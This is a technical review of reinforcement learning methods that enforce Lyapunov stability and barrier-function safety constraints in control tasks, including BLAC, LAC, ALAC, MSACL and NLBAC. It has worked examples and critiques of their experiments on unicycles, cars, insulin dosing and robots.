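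BLAC takes its stability lemma from an earlier method, LAC, and states it for the cost of the current policy. The lemma does not necessarily apply to a network fitted to data from a mixture of older policies. The mismatch should shrink as the policy settles and its own transitions fill the buffer, but it may be large early in training, when the policy changes fastest.

A critic that takes the action as an input avoids most of the problem. Du and colleagues train such a critic toward the target c + γQ'(x', π(x')), where Q' is a copy of the critic and π(x') is the current policy's action at the stored next state. *NLBAC* keeps BLAC's state-only loss but notes that the Lyapunov network could also take the action as an input. BLAC's experiments do not measure the size of the bias.

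### The unicycle and the five cars

Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC on two simulated tasks, in custom environments that gave it the model it needs. In the first, a unicycle drives to a destination past circular obstacles. Its forward and turning speeds are the actions, and a disturbance unknown to the nominal model alters its forward speed. For each obstacle, the barrier function is

h = ½(distance² − δ²),

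where δ is the minimum allowed distance. The distance runs from the obstacle to a point slightly ahead of the unicycle. This choice matters because turning does not move the unicycle's centre within one step, but it does move a point ahead of it.

The other task has five cars in a line on a straight road. The policy controls the fourth car, which should stay between 9 and 10 units behind the third without hitting the third or the fifth. The lead car's speed varies as 3 − 4 sin(t). The nominal model omits a 10 percent error in how the uncontrolled cars respond to acceleration. The barrier functions are the fourth car's gaps to the cars in front and behind, minus a minimum distance.

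In this task, the action sets the fourth car's velocity immediately, so the car has no braking distance. Braking distance is why distance is not a valid barrier function for a real car with weak brakes. In the *NLBAC* version of the task, the action controls acceleration instead, so the algorithm must predict two steps ahead to account for an action's effect on the gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested BLAC only where an action affects h within one step.

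They compared BLAC with four published algorithms. LAC is a model-free actor-critic method with a Lyapunov constraint. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the cumulative cost while keeping each policy update small. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier for cumulative cost to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They also compared BLAC with BAC, a version without the Lyapunov constraint.

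In learning curves averaged over ten random seeds, BLAC earned more reward than the other methods in both tasks and had far fewer safety violations than the four published algorithms. On the unicycle, its reward also rose in fewer episodes and fluctuated less. In the car task, violations under both BLAC and BAC fell rapidly to zero and stayed there. Both methods use the barrier constraint, so it appears to explain most of the safety gain, while the Lyapunov constraint mainly improved progress toward the goal.

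The comparison does not show that building constraints from replay data caused the improvement. BLAC had a nominal model, barrier functions that encoded the obstacles and a backup controller, and the four published algorithms had none of these. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also learn from fresh data and then discard it, so an advantage measured in episodes comes partly from having a replay buffer, regardless of how the constraints are built.

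Later results from the same group support this caution. The BLAC experiments included no outside method with barrier functions, but *NLBAC* also compares its method with SAC-RCBF, which uses them. It reports fewer violations for its method than for every other method except SAC-RCBF, although its method earned more reward than SAC-RCBF.

Zhao and colleagues also measured stability indirectly, using cumulative reward, because both tasks give reward for reaching the desired state. They did not report how often L fell as required, or how often the real next state satisfied the barrier condition.

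### BLAC for insulin dosing

Baldisseri and colleagues, a separate group in Italy, applied BLAC to a new problem, automated insulin delivery, and presented the results at the European Control Conference in July 2026. The barrier functions are G − 90 and 140 − G, where G is blood glucose in mg/dL, and the cost is the distance of G from 120. A linear model of a diabetic patient predicts the next state, with no learned correction. The study also adjusts random exploratory actions to approximately respect the barrier conditions, a safeguard that BLAC lacks.

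The test used a standard simulator with ten virtual adults and meals that varied randomly in time and size. The comparisons were a hospital dosing protocol from Yale, an unconstrained algorithm called TD3, and a version of TD3 with multipliers on cumulative costs.

| Method | Time at 90–140 mg/dL | Time below 90 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| TD3, unconstrained | 42.7% | 15.6% |
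| TD3 with cumulative constraints | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| BLAC | 40.1% | 3.6% |

Patients spent the least time below range under BLAC, and results also varied least across patients, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The paper gives two sets of standard deviations for the other methods, but the lowest figure in either is 5.9. The comparison between BLAC and the cumulative constraints doesn't isolate the effect of constraint type, because BLAC also had the patient model and used SAC instead of TD3.

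The upper barrier failed much of the time, although Baldisseri and colleagues describe BLAC as "ensuring stepwise feasibility". If both barrier conditions had held at every step, a patient who started between 90 and 140 would never have left that range. On average, the virtual patients spent about 60 percent of the time outside it, mostly above 140.

A likely reason is that 140 − G is not a valid control barrier function for this system. Insulin takes time to act, so after a large meal there may be no dose that keeps glucose below 140. The lower limit is easier to satisfy because the controller can withhold insulin before glucose falls too far. These figures describe the policy after training. Baldisseri and colleagues leave reducing violations during training to future work.

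## How can a Lyapunov constraint be estimated without a model?

BLAC has to predict the next state because its Lyapunov network takes only the state as input. The Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), the earlier method behind BLAC's stability lemma, avoids this prediction by also giving the critic the action. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed LAC for systems with unknown equations of motion. LAC uses only stored transitions (x, u, c, x'), where the cost c is the distance of the next state from the goal. For the point on the line, c = |x'|.

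### One inequality on an average

The ordinary Lyapunov condition must hold at every state. A learner with no model would have to test infinitely many pairs of consecutive states, which Han and colleagues give as the reason for replacing the condition with one inequality on an average. Let c_π(x) be the expected cost at x under the policy π, and let μ be the long-run distribution of the states that π visits. The system is stable in mean cost if a non-negative function L and positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ satisfy

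α₁ c_π(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ α₂ c_π(x) at every state x, and

E[L(x')] − E[L(x)] ≤ −α₃ E[c_π(x)], with x drawn from μ.

The theorem assumes that the states settle into a single long-run distribution and that runs can start from any state in the region where it guarantees stability.

The proof adds up the changes in L over N steps. The intermediate values cancel, leaving L at the end minus L at the start. Since L is never negative, the average change per step is at least −L(x₀)/N, which tends to zero as N grows. The inequality also limits the average change to at most −α₃ times the average cost, so the average cost must tend to zero.

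The choice of L matters little. Under the long-run distribution, x and x' are distributed identically, so the left side of the inequality is zero for any L with finite E[L]. The inequality can then hold only if the average cost is zero, so in the limit it comes close to restating stability in mean cost.

It is more informative on a finite run, where it becomes

α₃ (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1}) ≤ L(x₀) − L(x_N).

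If the point follows the policy u = −x, its distance from the goal shrinks by a tenth at each step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is L(x) = 8.26|x|. From x = 0.9, L starts at 7.43, so with α₃ = 0.5 the total undiscounted cost may not exceed 14.9, and it is actually 8.1. A policy that stands still incurs a cost of 0.9 at every step while L stays at 90, so it violates the constraint immediately.

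LAC also requires the policy to keep a minimum entropy, which can conflict with the theorem. If u has mean −x and standard deviation 0.5, the point keeps moving around the goal at an average distance of about 0.09. The expected cost never reaches zero, so this policy is not stable in mean cost, although it would be if it always took the mean action. A random policy can satisfy the theorem only if its randomness has no lasting effect near the goal.

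### A critic that takes the action as input

LAC's critic L(x, u) estimates the discounted cost of taking action u in state x and then following the policy. The network's output is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It can still be zero away from the goal or positive at it, so this form does not ensure positive definiteness, although Han and colleagues say it does.

Training moves L(x, u) toward the target c + γL̄(x', u'), where L̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. In Han and colleagues' published formula, u' is the action that maximises L̄, which would be the worst available action when L̄ represents a cost. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023), which introduces a successor called ALAC, instead takes u' from a slowly updated copy of the policy. With this target, L approximates the cost of the current policy once the copies have caught up.

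The policy then has to satisfy, on average over stored transitions,

L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + α₃c ≤ 0.

The current policy affects the constraint only through π(x'), its action at the stored next state. The second term uses the stored action u. No model is needed because the replay buffer already contains x', and the critic can evaluate an action at x' without a prediction of the state that follows.

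Han and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the stored action u. The first is that the estimate remains unbiased, which is true only if the current policy, not an older one, chose u. Their second reason is more convincing. If the second term were L(x, π(x)), the policy could reduce the residual by choosing a worse action at x, since that would raise the value from which L has to fall.

Two stored transitions show what the constraint measures. Both end at x' = 0.9, and α₃ = 0.5.

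| Stored transition | Current policy | L(x', π(x')) | L(x, u) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.9, u = 0 | u = −x | 7.43 | 8.26 | −0.38 |
| x = 1, u = −1 | Stands still | 90 | 90 | 0.45 |

The current policy passes in the first case because it moves toward the goal, and fails in the second because it stands still, even though the old policy did the opposite in each case. The residual therefore describes the current policy, unlike the stored residuals in which L depends only on the state.

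### How demanding is the constraint?

If the critic is accurate, L(x, u) = c + γL(x', π(x')). Substituting this into the residual gives

(1 − γ) L(x', π(x')) − (1 − α₃)c.

The first term is a weighted average of future distances from the goal under the current policy, starting from x', and the cost c is the distance at x'. The constraint therefore requires this average to be at most 1 − α₃ times the distance at x'. The old action only determined which x' the record contains, so LAC does not need importance weights. This depends on the choice of cost, because if c also included the effort of the stored action, a wasteful old action would loosen the constraint on the current policy.

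When γ is close to 1, the constraint can be very loose. If a policy multiplies the distance by a constant factor r at each step, it satisfies the constraint when

r ≤ (1 − α₃)/(1 − γα₃).

With γ = 0.99, this gives the following minimum speeds:

| α₃ | Smallest permitted reduction per step | Steps from 0.9 to within 0.01 of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | About 4,050 |
| 0.5 | 1% | About 450 |
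| 0.9 | 8% | About 52 |
| 0.99 | 50% | About 7 |

No policy can satisfy the constraint with α₃ above 1 unless the costs are zero.

LAC enforces the constraint with a multiplier λ, which it updates by

λ ← max(0, λ + δ × average residual),

where δ is a learning rate. Unlike BLAC, LAC does not clip its residuals, so λ can fall as well as rise.

LAC's policy loss contains only the Lyapunov term, weighted by λ, and the entropy term, weighted by its own multiplier, with no separate reward to maximise. Since only L(x', π(x')) depends on the policy, the Lyapunov term pushes the policy in the same direction as an ordinary actor-critic that minimises discounted cost. LAC is therefore close to SAC trained on costs, with the constraint setting the balance between cost and randomness. Once the policy meets the constraint, λ shrinks and the loss puts less weight on reaching the goal faster.

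Without clipping, the average can also satisfy the constraint when the policy fails from some states. Suppose the policy moves toward the goal from the right but stands still on the left, and the minibatch contains next states 0.9 and −0.3. With α₃ = 0.5, the residuals are −0.38 and +0.15, so their average is negative and the constraint holds, even though the point never leaves −0.3. The theorem's inequality would fail for this policy if some runs started on the left, because the long-run average cost would stay positive. LAC averages over the buffer, which can contain many more states from which the policy does well.

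### When is discounted cost a Lyapunov function?

A discounted cost does not have to fall at every step, even if the policy eventually reaches the goal. With deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, L(x) = c + γL(x'), so L(x') = (L(x) − c)/γ. Substituting this into the Lyapunov condition L(x') ≤ (1 − β)L(x) and rearranging gives

c ≥ (1 − γ(1 − β)) L(x).

For the policy u = −x, the cost is 0.9|x| and L is 8.26|x|. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the right side is 0.109 × 8.26|x| = 0.9|x|. The condition holds with equality because L falls by exactly 10 percent per step.

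With β = 0, the condition becomes c ≥ (1 − γ)L(x). The right side is a weighted average of present and future costs, so L rises whenever the present cost is below that average. This can happen under a good policy, for example when a car must back away from a parking space before entering it. Suppose the cost is 0.1 now, 1 for each of the next ten steps and zero afterwards. With γ = 0.9, L rises from 5.96 to 6.51 at the first step. With γ = 0.99, it falls slightly, from 9.57 to 9.56. A discount factor near 1 makes L resemble the total remaining cost, which cannot rise as the system incurs those costs.

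The upper bound in LAC's theorem, L(x) ≤ α₂c, guarantees that L falls by a fixed fraction at every step if it holds at every state with α₂ below 1/(1 − γ). For u = −x, α₂ is 9.17, well below the limit of 100. Under a policy that leaves the state unchanged, L = 100c, so α₂ equals the limit and L does not fall.

There may be no α₂ for which the upper bound holds, although Han and colleagues write that value functions "naturally satisfy" the two-sided bound, and *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* makes the same claim. The lower bound holds with α₁ = 1, because L equals the present cost plus future costs that cannot be negative. The upper bound fails if the cost is zero now but the policy later leaves the goal.

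For example, suppose that the policy moves from x = 0.5 straight to the goal with u = −5 but, once there, pushes right with u = 1. The cost at 0.5 is zero because the next state is the goal. The following step costs 0.1, so L(0.5) is at least 0.099, which is larger than any multiple of the zero cost at 0.5. Even if c never exceeds c_max, L is bounded only by the constant c_max/(1 − γ), not by a multiple of the present cost.

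Even a stabilising policy can break the upper bound in tracking tasks, where LAC's cost covers only the part of the state that should follow a reference. If that part is position, a robot that crosses its target at high speed has zero cost for a moment and then overshoots.

This gap does not necessarily invalidate the theorem. The proof uses the upper bound only once, to justify exchanging a limit and an integral. If the states and costs are bounded, the fixed bound on L can justify this step instead. The conclusion about mean cost can then still hold, but the two-sided bound no longer guarantees that L shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step.

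### What LAC's experiments found

Han and colleagues compared LAC with SAC and with a modified version of SPPO, an earlier Lyapunov-based method. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, controlling simulated robots and making the protein level in a simulated gene network follow a reference signal. The researchers trained each method ten times from random starting parameters.

LAC converged in every task. SAC reached similar costs on the cart-pole and on three of the robots, but did worse on Minitaur, a four-legged robot, and sometimes failed on the gene networks. From 20 random initial states, all of LAC's gene-network trajectories converged to the reference. SAC's diverged in one network and oscillated around the reference in the other.

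The robustness tests favoured LAC more clearly, even though Han and colleagues first removed the SAC policies that had failed to converge. When they changed the pole length or the parameters of the gene network, LAC still tracked accurately, while SAC failed in every altered version. They also applied external disturbances, with 100 trials at each strength. LAC withstood these much better than SAC in the cart-pole and gene-network tasks, but both methods handled them well in FetchReach, a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target.

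Another experiment replaced the discounted cost with a plain sum of costs over a horizon N of 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps. All versions reached similar costs on the cart-pole, but policies trained with longer horizons let the pole fall more often after a push of 80 to 150 newtons at step 100.

A possible explanation is that the constraint requires a faster recovery when the horizon is shorter. L now sums the cost at the present step and the next N steps, so its change over one step is the cost N + 1 steps ahead minus the present cost. With α₃ = 0.5, the cost must therefore halve within six steps if N = 5, and within 21 steps if N = 20. At a constant rate, these are reductions of about 11 and 3 percent per step. With an unlimited horizon and γ = 0.99, the table above gives 1 percent.

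These results show that LAC's policies often behaved stably in simulation. They do not test the theorem directly, because the letter reports costs, failures and trajectories but not how often the Lyapunov inequality held.

### Tightening the constraint during training

The creators of ALAC object that LAC's condition cannot distinguish a policy that reaches the goal quickly from one that eventually gets there. They replace it with

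L(x') − L(x) ≤ −k[L(x) − pL(x')],

on average over the states visited, where k and p are numbers that change during training. If p = γ, the bracket equals the cost, and the condition is LAC's with α₃ = k. If p = 0, it becomes L(x') ≤ (1 − k)L(x), the ordinary Lyapunov condition with β = k.

ALAC sets k and p using its Lagrange multiplier m, which it keeps between 0 and 1. k is 1 − m, and p is the smaller of m and γ. When the policy satisfies the constraint, m falls and the constraint becomes stricter. L must fall by about 1 percent per step at m = 0.9, by a third at m = 0.5, and by 89 percent at m = 0.1. The constraint stops tightening when the policy can only just meet it. In LAC, the designer fixes the requirement in advance, and the constraint stops pushing the policy to change once the policy meets it.

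*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* compares ALAC with six other methods on ten simulated tasks, using five random seeds. It also tests LAC with a larger α₃. The table gives accumulated costs in the paper's scaled units, where lower is better. The SAC column shows results for SAC trained on the same costs.

| Task | SAC | LAC | LAC, larger α₃ | ALAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
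| Cart-pole | 22.7 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 26.2 |
| Point on a circle | 111.8 | 958.6 | 112.0 | 111.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 16.6 | 119.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Swimmer | 53.7 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Ant | 155.2 | 166.9 | 125.6 | 101.0 |
| Humanoid | 441.9 | 431.3 | 368.3 | 354.6 |
| Minitaur | 692.2 | 612.2 | 666.6 | 493.0 |
| Space robot, reaching | 8.9 | 35.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Space robot, random target | 38.4 | 33.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
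| Space robot, two arms | 36.1 | 66.3 | 63.6 | 26.1 |

With its original setting, LAC beat SAC on only four of the ten tasks. Raising α₃ lowered LAC's cost on eight, sometimes enormously, which fits the earlier calculation that a small α₃ permits very slow progress. Much of ALAC's advantage over LAC therefore seems to come from a stricter constraint. ALAC still had a lower cost than the stricter LAC on every task, though several of the differences are tiny compared with the variation between runs. The paper reports that the stricter LAC still violated its stability constraint often on many tasks.

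With the constraint made as strict as possible by fixing p at 0, ALAC reached similar costs but had more violations, which the paper attributes to the lack of any reasonable policy that could satisfy the constraint. Fixing k at 0.1 also gave worse results than adjusting it.

Unlike LAC's critic, ALAC's is zero at the goal by construction. In the experiments, another method, TNLF, had the opposite failure early in training, when its Lyapunov function was nearly zero everywhere. The function then gave the policy little guidance, and TNLF settled on poor policies in many tasks, although it had the lowest cost of all the methods on Humanoid and Minitaur.

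### Learning from sequences of transitions

LAC and ALAC obtain L by predicting cost, then test whether L decreases. In *MSACL*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate network V to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions directly. They assume deterministic dynamics and aim for exponential stability, meaning the distance from the goal shrinks at least geometrically, up to a constant factor.

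One term in the training loss keeps V between one and two times the squared distance from the goal, replacing the doubtful cost-based bound. Another term compares V at states up to n − 1 steps apart in the same stored run, where V should fall to at most 0.85^k of its starting value over k steps. The buffer therefore holds sequences of n transitions.

Stored runs often come from bad policies, so if the Lyapunov function V were trained to fall along all of them, it would not indicate whether a run is approaching the goal. MSACL therefore labels each later state in a sequence. The state k steps after the start is labelled positive if its distance from the goal is at most √2 × 0.85^(k/2) times the starting distance, and negative otherwise. The loss penalises V if it has not fallen by a required amount at a positive state, or if it has fallen by that amount at a negative one.

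The factor √2 makes a positive label easier to get at first. A point that stands still gets positive labels for four steps and negative ones from the fifth. After 19 steps, a positive label requires the point's distance to have fallen to 30 percent of its starting value or less. Longer sequences therefore separate good runs from bad ones more reliably.

The later states in a sequence depend on several old actions, so MSACL returns to importance sampling. It stores the probability density of each action, caps each density ratio at 1, and multiplies the ratios along the sequence. The cap prevents huge weights but makes old sequences count for very little. If the old policy had mean 0 and the current one has mean 0.8, both with standard deviation 0.5, a stored action of 0 has a ratio of 0.28. After three such steps, the weight is 0.02. Information about long horizons must therefore come mostly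 from sequences collected by policies similar to the current one.

The policy update adds a stability term to SAC's objective. This term is positive when V fell by more than the required amount over the stored sequence, and the update makes the first action of such a sequence more likely. The term reweights only that first action because Zhang, Xing and colleagues found the product of all the ratios too variable for training the policy. It therefore still reflects the later actions of older policies. LAC avoids this by using its critic to evaluate the current action.

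Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested MSACL on six simulated tasks. They selected the best of five trained policies for each method and started it from 100 fixed states. The table shows how often the system came within 0.01 of the goal and the average number of steps it took when it did.

| Task | SAC, reached | LAC, reached | MSACL, reached | LAC, steps | MSACL, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 168.6 | 59.0 |
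| Pendulum | 74% | 78% | 98% | 111.6 | 42.5 |
| Ducted fan | 95% | 100% | 100% | 102.0 | 68.9 |
| Two-link robot | 67% | 100% | 100% | 92.6 | 41.5 |
| Car following a path | 85% | 17% | 99% | 221.1 | 96.4 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 49.7 |

MSACL's advantage is large, but the comparison somewhat favors it. MSACL's reward included a bonus for coming within a small distance of the goal (the paper gives 0.01 as an example), while LAC trained on a quadratic cost with no such bonus. Measured by that cost, LAC did slightly better than MSACL on the ducted fan and the two-link robot. On the quadrotor, LAC always came within 0.2 of the reference, but it took 472 steps on average to get there and did not stay long.

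The effect of the sequence length n varied by task. The two-link robot reached the goal in every trial with n = 20, but in fewer than three-quarters of trials with n = 15 or less. On the ducted fan, increasing n from 10 to 20 lowered the success rate from 100 to 95 percent. The main results for the ducted fan and the car match those for n = 10, so Zhang, Xing and colleagues appear to have chosen n separately for each task, although they recommend 20 as a default. Their runs with n = 1 provide little evidence about one-step constraints, because a sequence of one transition has no later state to compare under their definition of the loss. Both stability terms therefore vanish, leaving a method close to SAC.

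The MSACL paper states that the method has no formal stability guarantee, because the Lyapunov function V is only an approximation fitted to samples. Combining the method with formal verification is planned as future work.

### Other variants

Other papers apply the idea in different control settings. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) presents a model-free agent whose critic is the Lyapunov function. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) extends LAC to distributed control, in which several controllers jointly run one plant. It compares this method with open-loop control and nonlinear model predictive control, which plans ahead using equations of the process. The designers still chose thresholds and learning rates by trial and error.

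*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a probabilistic guarantee for finite samples, arguing that earlier guarantees such as LAC's require infinite data. *LC-SAC* (2026) adds a Lyapunov criterion to SAC's policy loss using Koopman operator theory, which describes nonlinear dynamics as linear dynamics in a larger set of variables. According to the *LC-SAC* paper, learning the Lyapunov function can itself become a bottleneck.

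*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) makes the critic's value decrease by adjusting its coefficients while the controller runs. With fixed coefficients, the critic must be positive away from the goal but need not decrease. The adjustment enforces the decrease only when all the constraints are compatible, and the method requires a known model of the system.

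## How can a barrier constraint be estimated without a model?

LAC needs no model because its critic takes the action as an input, and a learner can estimate a barrier constraint the same way. If the learner can compute the barrier function h at any stored state, it only has to learn the value of h after the next step. If the replay buffer records only whether a violation occurred, the learner also has to find a barrier function.

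### Predicting the next value of a known h

Suppose h is the distance to a wall, which the program can compute at every stored state. It can then train a network G(x, u) to predict h(x'). Each stored transition gives one training example, with x and the stored action u as inputs and h(x') as the target. The constraint residual for the current policy is

(1 − η)h(x) − G(x, π(x)),

and the policy's gradient comes from the way G changes with the action.

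For the point and the wall, suppose the replay buffer holds three transitions. Two start at x = 0.9, with pushes of 0 and 0.8, and end with h(x') = 0.10 and 0.02. The third starts at x = 0.5 with a push of −0.8 and ends with h(x') = 0.58. The only linear function that fits all three is

G(x, u) = 1 − x − 0.1u.

At x = 0.9 with a push of 0.8, the residual is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, the true violation. Requiring G to be at least 0.8(1 − x) gives u ≤ 2(1 − x), the same safety filter that the equation of motion gave earlier. The learner has still estimated the coefficient 0.1, but only through its effect on h. For a robot with 30 state variables and one obstacle, G has one output, while a model of the next state has 30.

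If G overestimates h(x') by up to e, the constraint guarantees only h(x') ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − e, and h can fall to −e/η over many steps. With η = 0.2 and e = 0.01, the point can end up 0.05 beyond the wall. Adding e to the required value of G fixes this, but e must bound the overestimate for the actions the current policy chooses. The average error over stored actions may be too low, because the policy update favors high-reward actions that satisfy the constraint, including those that satisfy it only because G is too high.

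### States from which no action is safe

A perfect G does not help if h itself is unsuitable, as distance to a wall is for a car with weak brakes. Suppose the point is now such a car, with speed v, and the action a sets its acceleration:

x' = x + 0.1v, v' = v + 0.1a, with a between −1 and 1.

At x = 0.5 and v = 1, the car is 0.5 from the wall. Under full braking it travels 0.1 + 0.09 + … + 0.01 = 0.55 before it stops, so it crosses the wall on the eighth step. With η = 0.2, the barrier condition holds on the first step, when h falls from 0.5 to 0.4. To also meet it on the second step, the car would have to brake at a = −2, twice its limit.

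The gradient with respect to a is also zero, because h(x') = 1 − x − 0.1v does not contain a. Predicting h two steps ahead, as *NLBAC* does in its car task, restores the gradient but does not increase the car's maximum braking.

Subtracting the stopping distance from 1 − x gives a valid barrier function. For forward speeds in multiples of 0.1, the function is 1 − x − v(v + 0.1)/2, and its value stays constant under full braking. But a designer must know how hard the car can brake to write this formula, and that is part of the model.

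A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but one will follow. In the *NLBAC* paper, Zhao and colleagues define the term both for every policy and for a given policy. The state x = 0.5, v = 1 is irrecoverable under every policy. From x = 0.4 at the same speed, the car stops at 0.95 if the policy brakes but crosses the wall if it coasts, so that state is irrecoverable only under the coasting policy.

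### State-action barrier functions

He and colleagues remove the need to predict x' by judging each state and action together. Their state-action barrier function consists of a function Q(x, u) and a safe set S. In their paper, values of zero or less are safe, so the signs are reversed here to match h ≥ 0. The definition has three conditions:

- S is not empty and satisfies the designer's constraints.
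- At every state in S, some action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
- At every state in S, any action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to another state in S.

A controller that starts in S and always chooses an action with Q ≥ 0 therefore never leaves S. The definition doesn't limit how quickly the system approaches the edge of S, so it resembles the ordinary barrier condition with η = 1.

He and colleagues give three ways to learn Q. The one closest to ordinary reinforcement learning solves

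Q(x, u) = min{ h(x), max over u' of Q(x', u') }.

Q(x, u) is then the smallest value that h will ever take if the system takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. For the car at x = 0.4 and v = 1, braking has Q = 0.05 and coasting has Q = −0.05, although both put the car at x = 0.5 after one step. Q differs between the two actions because it also depends on h at states after x'.

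The training loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation over stored transitions. The values of x, u and x' come from the buffer, h comes from the designer, and the maximum over u' is computed with the network. Data from old policies cause no mismatch because u is an input and the target is based on the best later actions, not the ones those policies would take. The method assumes deterministic dynamics.

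Information about a distant violation travels back one step per update. Suppose Q starts as the smaller of h(x) and h(x'). If the car coasts at x = 0.4 and then brakes fully, it crosses the wall on the ninth step, so Q for coasting becomes negative only after eight exact updates. The data must also cover the states along that path.

The equation has no discount factor and can have several solutions. If h never falls below −0.5, a network that returns −0.5 everywhere satisfies the equation but classifies every action as unsafe. He et al. prove that any solution with at least one non-negative value is a valid state-action barrier function, and that the correct solution has the largest safe set. In one version of the method, they add a term with weight ρ that pushes Q upward, toward that solution.

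This extra term can make dangerous actions look safe. With fixed targets, it raises each fitted value by ρ/2, and these errors add up as values pass back through the equation. For the coasting car, the lowest point of h is eleven steps ahead, so twelve errors accumulate. With ρ = 0.01, they raise Q from −0.05 to +0.01, assuming the network can fit every value exactly. In the experiments, the version with this term generally learned larger safe sets, but this calculation shows that a larger learned set is not necessarily better.

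The lack of discounting also prevents a safety guarantee, because errors can grow without limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount factor shrinks them at each update. He et al. tried the method with and without discounting, and both versions trained stably and learned similar safe sets.

### Starting from a barrier or a safe controller

Stronger assumptions make it possible to bound the errors. If the designer already has a valid barrier function B with decay factor β = 1 − η, the learner can compute the target

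min{ h(x), B(x')/β }

for each stored transition and fit Q by regression. Here h describes the designer's constraints, and B also accounts for irrecoverable states. He and colleagues call this their most sample-efficient method, but it requires someone to have solved the problem of irrecoverable states already.

The remaining method starts from a controller known to be safe from some states, such as an emergency braking rule. The learner does not need the controller's formula. It runs the controller from many starting states and labels a whole run safe if it meets the constraints and reaches a chosen terminal set in time. It then trains Q(x, u) together with a function q(x) that marks the safe set. At states on safe runs, the two functions must satisfy

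Q(x, expert's action) ≥ βq(x), and q(x') ≥ Q(x, u) for every action u.

If q(x) ≥ 0, the first inequality ensures that at least the expert's action is acceptable. The second ensures that every acceptable action leads to a state where q is also non-negative. The controller can therefore choose better actions than the expert's. The data must include other actions from the same states, since the expert's runs alone don't show where those actions lead.

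Suppose the learned functions satisfy both inequalities to within an error ε. He and colleagues prove that the controller stays safe, and always has an acceptable action, with two adjustments. It must accept actions with

Q(x, u) ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β),

and q must include an extra safety margin of 2ε/(1 − β) in the original constraints. Accepting slightly negative values may seem unsafe, but without this allowance the controller might find no acceptable action at all. The safety margin compensates for it.

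In the vehicle experiment, β was 0.1 and ε was 0.083 at the training samples, so the required margin was 0.18. The experiment used a margin of 0.2. With β = 0.9, the required margin would have been 1.66. One constraint keeps the vehicle's speed between 0 and 1, so any margin above 0.5 would have left no permitted speed.

### Results on a simulated vehicle

In the experiment, a vehicle with four state variables had to reach a goal among four circular obstacles. He et al. trained the reinforcement learning version of Q on a million random state-action samples. For the expert version, they ran a potential-field controller, which steers toward the goal and away from obstacles, from 10,000 starting states for 200 steps each.

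The expert's safe set was smaller. The expert got stuck inside an obstacle from one starting position, so the function learned from it classified that position as unsafe and could not help there. The reinforcement learning version guided the vehicle around the obstacle.

The researchers then used the reinforcement learning version as a safety filter and compared it with one that used a learned model and a learned ordinary barrier function. Both filters classified all 141 starting states as safe. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation.

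| Controller | No filter | Filter with learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field, attraction only | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Potential field with repulsion | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| DDPG, no safety penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| DDPG with safety penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

DDPG is a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. A valid filter would have kept all 141 runs safe, so the five failed DDPG runs in the third column show that the learned Q was not fully valid or that the optimiser sometimes failed to find an acceptable action. These results also come from the version of the method that has no guarantee.

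Model predictive control was safe in 95.6 percent of runs with a horizon of 15 steps and in all runs with 20 or 25. It took 17 to 81 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 to 3 for the state-action filter.

He and colleagues suggest that the model-based filter did worse because errors in its model and its barrier function compounded. However, the task is only a mild test of avoiding irrecoverable states, because it has few of them. The vehicle can brake from full speed within about 0.1 units on a field 5.2 units wide. The method also needs data in which the vehicle violates its constraints, and a function of both state and action needs more samples than a function of state alone.

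### A barrier learned from violations

All of these methods require a numerical h or a safe controller. *NLBAC* can learn from a simpler record that shows only whether each state was a violation. It defines a signal b(x), which is 0 at a permitted state and a negative constant D at a violation. The certificate is the expected discounted sum of this signal under the policy π:

H(x) = E[b(x₀) + γb(x₁) + γ²b(x₂) + …], starting from x₀ = x.

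Lemma 1 of the paper shows that H is a barrier certificate for π. If the policy never causes a violation from x, every term in H(x) is zero, so H(x) = 0. The next state is also safe under π, so H is zero there and the barrier inequality holds as 0 ≥ 0. If a violation occurs with probability p after n steps, the term for step n is γⁿpD, which is negative. No other term can cancel it because b is never positive, so H(x) < 0.

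The lemma assumes that every run from an irrecoverable state reaches a violation within N steps. H would be negative at these states even without this assumption, since a violation after any finite delay leaves a negative term. The assumption adds a minimum gap by ensuring that H is at most γᴺD at irrecoverable states. A critic with errors smaller than half this gap could separate safe states from unsafe ones.

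With D = −20, the value in *NLBAC*'s unicycle task, and γ = 0.99, one certain violation contributes the following amounts to H:

| Steps until the violation | Contribution to H |
|---|---|
| 10 | −18.1 |
| 100 | −7.3 |
| 500 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 | −0.0009 |

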